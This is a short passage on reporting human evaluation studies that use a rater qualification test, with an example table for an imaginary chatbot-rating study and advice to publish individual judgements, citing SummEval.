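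A study with a qualification test needs some further details. Belz and Thomson tell researchers to leave excluded raters out of the total, so a completed form may not show how many people failed the test. Their question about payment asks what kind of payment raters received, not how much. A fuller report might contain entries like these, for an imaginary study:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform filters | Prolific; fluent English; approval rate of at least 99% |
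| Test items | 20 real chatbot answers, published with the key; two experts wrote the key independently; pass mark 16 |
| Numbers | 223 took the test, 45 passed, 40 took part, 2 removed for failing gold items |
| Pay | £9 an hour for the test and the main study, based on median times |
| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha 0.52; same answer on 84% of repeated items |
| Accuracy | 80% agreement with experts on 400 random items (76% to 84%); both kinds of mistake listed for each chatbot |

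Researchers should also publish the individual judgements, with a code for each rater and the name of the system that produced each output. Fabbri and colleagues released SummEval's ratings in 2020, which allowed Narayanan to discover six years later that the crowd's scores did not distinguish between the systems.
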